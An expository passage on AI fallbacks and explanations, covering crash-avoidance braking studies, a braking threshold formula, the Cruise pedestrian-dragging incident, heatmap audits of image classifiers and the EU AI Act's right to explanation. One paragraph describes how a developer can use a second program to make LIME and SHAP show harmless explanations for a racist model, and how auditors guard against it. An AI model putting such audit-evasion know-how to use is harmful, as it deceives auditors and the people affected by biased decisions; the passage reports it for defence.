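In 2017, Cicchino used American crash records to compare cars that warn the driver with cars that also brake automatically. Compared with similar cars without a warning, cars that only warned the driver of a collision ahead ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. The buyers of such cars may differ from other drivers, but the gap fits Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, in which automatic brakes usually prevented the collision.

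A 2022 study by Cicchino found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but it found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night. A fallback can respond only to what its sensors detect, and it may fail in the same conditions as the system it backs up unless it has different sensors or simpler rules.

Designers also have to decide how certain the system must be before it acts. If an unnecessary stop costs $C$, a failure to stop does harm $H$ and $p$ is the probability of that harm, stopping is the better choice when

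$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a crash is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of a crash exceeds 0.1%. That threshold will cause many unnecessary stops, and each may be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. Uber's concern about false alarms was therefore legitimate, but its one-second delay used up time without the operator knowing.

The safe state can be hard to define. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. Even stopping a car safely requires some understanding of the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, its planned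 safe response to a collision. Staying still would have been safer, but the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected that she was underneath.

A fallback needs testing like any other decision the system makes, including in cases where the system has wrong information about its surroundings. People still play an important role by choosing the trigger and the safe state beforehand and deciding afterwards when the system may restart.

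### Explanations with days to spare

Explanations are more useful to people who don't have to decide immediately. In the scheme by Gaube and colleagues, these people include developers who look for problems across many cases and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Both can compare many explanations and check them by experiment.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to examine a program that recognised objects in photographs. For pictures of horses, the heatmaps often highlighted a small line of text that named the photograph's source and appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the text, the program no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the program reported a horse. No operator could run these tests in the middle of a decision, but an engineer who finds such a fault before release can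 protect everyone who would have used the program.

Heatmaps don't always reveal such faults. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanation methods were poor at revealing irrelevant cues that the user didn't already suspect, especially cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated that a model relied on an irrelevant cue when it did not. Explanations are therefore a good source of suspicions to test, but heatmaps that reveal no faults do not show that a model is sound.

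A developer can also mislead auditors by using a second program to make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for a racist model. Auditors can guard against this by insisting on access to the model itself and testing it on realistic cases that differ only in the feature of interest.

After an accident, investigators need to know what the system detected, when, and how it responded. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had stored its changing classifications of the woman. These would have been useless to the driver at the time, but they revealed a fault in how the software tracked the woman, which engineers could correct. The record came from ordinary logging, not a post-hoc explanation method, so a company that wants to learn from accidents should first make sure its systems keep such logs.

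The people a system makes decisions about may also need explanations. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on human oversight concentrates on the operator and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some of these people a right to an explanation. As quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), it covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system in the Act's listed areas. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

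It is unclear when this right will begin in practice. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the amending law did not postpone. But the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people may struggle to use the right before then.

Someone contesting a decision usually has days or weeks, and can check facts that the operator could not. Someone who was refused a loan may learn from an explanation that the system counted a debt they had already repaid, and send the bank the receipt. The explanation still has to be faithful, because one that left out the debt would send them looking for the wrong document.
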